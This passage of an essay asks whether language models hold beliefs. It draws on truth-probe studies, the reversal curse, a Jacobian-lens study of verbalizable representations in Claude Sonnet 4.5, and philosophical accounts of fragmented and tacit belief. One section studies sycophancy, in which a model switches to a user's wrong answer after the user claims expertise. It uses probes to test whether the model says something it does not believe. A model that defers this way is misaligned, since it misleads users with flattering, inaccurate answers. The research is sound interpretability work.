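A probe can do worse than chance if the activations contain two relevant directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), credit this explanation to Bürger and colleagues (2024), who found that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Suppose the first entry of an activation records whether the statement is true, and the second records whether it mentions a city together with its own country:

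| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | (1, 2) |
| Tokyo is in Kenya | (−1, −2) |
| Tokyo isn't in Kenya | (1, −2) |
| Tokyo isn't in Japan | (−1, 2) |

If we fit a probe to the first two rows, θ is (2, 4). The true statement "Tokyo isn't in Kenya" then scores 2 − 8 = −6, and the false statement "Tokyo isn't in Japan" scores −2 + 8 = 6, so the probe gets both wrong. If we fit it to all four rows, the second entry averages to zero, so θ is (2, 0) and the probe gets every row right. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a direction for truth.

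Results also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on negated ones, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Adarsh and colleagues report that consistent truth directions emerged in the more capable models. However, the study counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as successful transfer, which is a low bar for calling something a belief.

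### How far truth directions carry

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe fitted to any one of these worked well on the other four.

The same probes failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this case, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected should have scored near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they didn't reliably track either.

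A single probe fitted to all the data did well everywhere, so poor transfer between two subjects doesn't rule out a direction that works for both. But such a direction can exist even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model marks truths about places along (1, 0) and truths about numbers along (0, 1), and no later operation uses both marks. A probe with the direction (1, 1) would still work for both subjects, because the researchers have combined the two marks themselves.

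When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model therefore may not use the direction that is best for reading truth across subjects.

Ying and colleagues also found a way to predict when a probe will transfer. The ordinary angle between two probes' directions explained only 56 per cent of the variation in transfer. Most of the 8,192 entries in an activation hardly vary in these data, so two probes can differ greatly in those entries and still sort statements in the same way. When the researchers gave less weight to directions in which activations vary little, the angle explained 98 per cent.

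*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that information about factual truth appears in early layers but becomes separate from information about negation only in the middle layers. Information about arithmetical truth keeps emerging through the late layers. Telling the model to judge whether statements are correct also changed the fitted truth directions. When statements required counting over a list of more than two items, the directions' transfer to them could fall to chance, even if the facts were familiar.

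Different formats might explain some of this, since a model may represent numbers on circles but landmark locations in some other way. The simpler explanation is that a model can't mark a claim about a count as true until it has counted, and a probe at a fixed layer may read a layer before the count is finished. To test for a difference in format, researchers would have to compare the directions at the layers where each calculation has finished.

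It isn't obvious why training on text should produce a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer that shows one way this could happen. In its training data, true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Tracking which kind of text it was processing helped the network predict what came next. A direction that arises in this way could represent either the truth of a statement or the reliability of the text, and these differ when a reliable source makes a mistake.

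### Truth in context

The statements in a prompt can also change how a model represents the ones that follow. For example, a prompt might give the premise "December is during the winter for New York" before the hypothesis "In New York, days are shortest in December". Schouten and colleagues distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might measure at the hypothesis. A prior belief does not depend on the premise. A conditional belief takes what the text says about the premise as true, so affirming the premise and denying it have different effects. A marginal belief depends on the model's own belief about the premise, so it should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

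One study tested Llama-2 and OLMo models on school science questions. One probe for Llama-2-7b was fitted to hypotheses without premises. It gave hypotheses that followed from their premises an average probability of 0.78 when the text affirmed the premises and 0.59 when it denied them. For hypotheses that contradicted their premises, the averages were 0.24 when the text affirmed the premises and 0.41 when it denied them. Because these probabilities change with the premises, they look more like conditional beliefs than prior or marginal ones.

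But irrelevant text also affected the probe. When the researchers replaced the letters of a premise with random characters, the gibberish moved the probe's output about as far, on average, as the real premise had. Fitting the probe to examples with premises roughly halved this effect. If a person's measured confidence about the seasons changed this much after she read gibberish, we would think either that she was confused or that we were measuring something other than her confidence.

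An intervention gave better evidence that the model uses the direction. In Llama-2-13b, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations at an affirmed premise towards falsity, without intervening on the hypothesis. The probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of those that contradicted it rose. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions from the text, although they measured the effect with the same probe rather than by what the model went on to write.

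Adarsh and colleagues compared the truth direction for statements with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers. So a probe fitted to isolated sentences is most likely to work in a conversation if researchers apply it to the middle layers.

### What one probe can support

Suppose a probe labels "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true. If the probe has also sorted unfamiliar statements correctly, and moving the model's activations along the probe's direction changes the model's later answers as predicted, the model probably uses information that distinguishes truths from falsehoods in texts like these.

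We can't yet say that the model believes the tower is in Paris, because the probe might track what people usually say, what the prompt has asserted, or whether the text seems reliable. To find out which, we need to test the probe on statements where these differ, such as a common misconception in an otherwise accurate text. Even a probe that detected truth perfectly wouldn't show what the model does with the information, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their conditions.

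A failed probe also does not show that a model has no belief. In the Tokyo example, the information was present, but the probe had mixed it with something else. Probes provide little evidence about format, because a probe's score changes smoothly with the activation even if later layers only distinguish two regions.

### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that language models can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. This is known as the reversal curse, and it makes a model seem both to have a piece of information and to lack it. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33 per cent. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. When the researchers trained models on invented facts in one direction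 and tested them in the other, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Training on next-token prediction helps to explain this. A sentence that begins with "Tom Cruise" and ends with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the network to produce her name after his, but does not directly train it to produce his name after hers. Few texts introduce Tom Cruise as her son.

The reversal curse isn't a fixed limit of transformers. Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that also training on text in reverse order can largely remove it. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding inferences such as "B is A" to the training data also helps. A current model may also find the right answer by searching the web, or by listing famous people and recalling each one's mother, even if its weights still store the fact in only one direction.

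Storage and training therefore explain the reversal curse better than format does. A card index filed by child's name would have the same limitation whether the cards contained sentences, numbers or family trees, and adding a second set filed by parent's name would remove it.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes sometimes get more answers right than the models they read. On the science questions, Llama-2-7b's own output was right about 80 per cent of the time, while the best probe reached 96 per cent. But researchers had fitted that probe to labelled examples, which showed it what to look for, whereas the model had to work out from the prompt what it was supposed to judge. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model knew more than it said.

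Ying and colleagues studied sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They first asked a model questions from a test of science and mathematics. They then asked again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and gave an answer, such as "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley... I believe the answer is (A)". They collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer and matched cases in which it kept its own.

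Probes fitted to ordinary truths barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The model may have come to represent the user's answer as true, in which case its belief had changed and it wasn't lying. Or it may still have represented the answer as false, but along a direction these probes didn't measure. A probe fitted to the sycophantic cases themselves scored above 0.95, so the model's activations do differ when it defers to a user, but that probe may detect deference rather than falsehood.

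Training clearly matters. Probes fitted to ordinary truths, with ethical statements left out, scored 0.74 on the sycophantic cases in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, before its training as an assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. The prompt also matters, since the user's note changed the answer. Neither result requires a new format, because the chat version could use the same kind of graded code along a different direction.

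Researchers could test whether the model's belief had changed by asking it to do a further calculation that depends on the disputed answer, without showing the user the result. If the model used its original answer, that would suggest it had deferred to the user only in what it said.

### What a model can put into words

Reports can also fail because the information never reaches the part of the network that produces them. This may have happened when Claude described how it added 36 and 59 but left out its estimate of the sum's size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) studies which representations a model can report, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It takes the idea of a "global workspace" from neuroscience, where it means a limited store of information that many brain processes can read.

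They calculated how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the network's final activations, both at that position and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gave a matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J and compares the result with the model's output vector for each token. This gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. J is averaged across prompts because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Each word has its own direction, and about 25 of these directions are active at a time. The part of an activation that they capture, the "J-space", never accounts for more than about 10 per cent of the variation.

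When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This might be expected, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. The researchers therefore split other concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

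The same directions affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Swaps like this worked in 70 per cent of 50 problems. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, ordinary swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials.

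Other abilities hardly depend on the J-space. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed which language it said it was reading, and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on problems like the spider question almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

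### One count in two places

The most useful experiment for the question of format tested how Sonnet handles line breaks in passages with lines of about 46 characters. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the lines in the right places, and the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The answer changed to "65", but the swap did not affect where the model broke lines.

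Here the model uses a count for one task but can't report it until it brings the count into a second place. A difference in format is a reasonable explanation. Storage can't explain it, because the count isn't a fact in the weights, and the prompt determines only whether the conversion happens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count lies on a curve, and boundary heads compare it with the line width. Answering a question requires a representation that can lead to a number word. If Sonnet counts as Haiku does, it has one content in two vehicles, and different operations read each.

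The second vehicle may be more than a nominal label, since some of the order seems to survive the conversion. When the researchers asked Sonnet to keep count silently, the lens showed "forty" for a line of 40 characters, along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. For countries, the code looks more like a set of labels. When the researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions, the activation in early layers followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them, much as we would expect from Shea's regions.

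The lens has limits that matter for belief. It has a direction only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words, and the model might have a workspace in early layers that the lens can't detect. Its list of words, like a list of active features, doesn't show what claim the model represents. When the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, so a concept's presence in the workspace doesn't show whether the model believes something or is only imagining it.

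The evidence also comes mainly from one company's study of its own models. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is useful criticism but not a replication. They say they based it on several exchanges with one of the researchers, and that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

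### No belief, divided belief or partial belief

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could still believe that she is Tom Cruise's mother, because people have similar gaps. Most of us know that "dreamt" is an English word and how to spell it, but struggle to name a word that ends in "mt". The argument that models have no beliefs is stronger when their internal states respond to gibberish, because such states don't seem to track the world at all. It is weakest for states like the one for "France", which can guide answers to several different questions.

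David Lewis described a different possibility in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis said his beliefs were in fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker also held that one person can have several separate states of belief. Andy Egan has argued that this can be an advantage for a thinker with unreliable sources, since a mistake in one fragment needn't spread to the rest.

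Fragmentation fits the sycophantic model fairly well. One fragment contains the model's own answer, another contains the user's, and the note determines which one guides the reply. Fragmentation fits the reversal curse less well, because the model doesn't have a conflicting belief about Pfeiffer's son. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed a version that covers such cases, in which what someone knows depends on the question or task they face.

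We could invent a new fragment for every inconsistent answer, so the claim that a model's beliefs are fragmented has content only if we say in advance which prompts activate the same fragment. For example, if a note from an expert activates a fragment in which the model believes the user's answer, the model should also rely on that answer when it solves a related problem or explains a formula. If it repeats the user's answer but relies on its original one everywhere else, it is saying something it doesn't believe rather than switching between fragments.

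"Partial belief" often means a degree of confidence, but this sense doesn't help with the reversal curse. A model may be almost certain that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and an average confidence would describe neither case. "Partial belief" can also mean having only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, as in Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. This accurately describes a fact that works in one direction, and it avoids having to say simply that the model does or doesn't believe it. But it predicts little unless we specify which dispositions are present. Fragmentation makes the riskier prediction that the dispositions will come in coherent groups.

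### Tacit knowledge

Budding offers an alternative that doesn't use the concept of belief. She draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed tacit knowledge of a rule between explicit knowledge of it and mere conformity to it. A program with explicit knowledge looks up a stored statement of the rule. A system that merely conforms behaves in accordance with the rule, whatever happens inside it. Conformity is too weak to explain much, since a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils.

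Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour. Davies set three conditions for it. We must be able to describe the inputs and outputs in terms of their content. Inputs that the rule treats alike must share some feature that the processing responds to. And a single causal structure must be responsible for all the steps that fit the rule, which Davies called causal systematicity. He doubted that neural networks could meet these conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that some do. Part of her evidence comes from edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After a similar edit made the model place it in Berlin, the model also said that a walk to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate, which suggests that one structure produced several of the answers.

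This account makes the reversal curse much less puzzling. The model has a structure that takes it from Tom Cruise to his mother but none that takes it from her to him, so it tacitly knows only one of the two rules. The account also fits line breaking, where the boundary heads apply the same comparison to lines of any width. We can say that the model tacitly knows how to wrap text, whether or not it can report the count.

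Attributing tacit knowledge to a model is less informative when the model uses the same content for many purposes. The direction for "France" contributes to answers about capitals, languages and continents. We could describe this as tacit knowledge of three rules, but that would leave out that a single state contributes to all three kinds of answer, and that state is a better candidate for part of a belief. Attributing tacit knowledge also doesn't distinguish between a model taking something to be true and only supposing it for a story.

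Researchers could compare the tacit knowledge and fragmentation accounts by disabling the components that let a model name Tom Cruise's mother. If the model has tacit knowledge of a rule for naming people's mothers, it should also lose the ability to name other people's mothers but keep its other knowledge of Tom Cruise. If the fact belongs to a fragment that guides conversations about him, the model should also become worse at recalling his films and his age.
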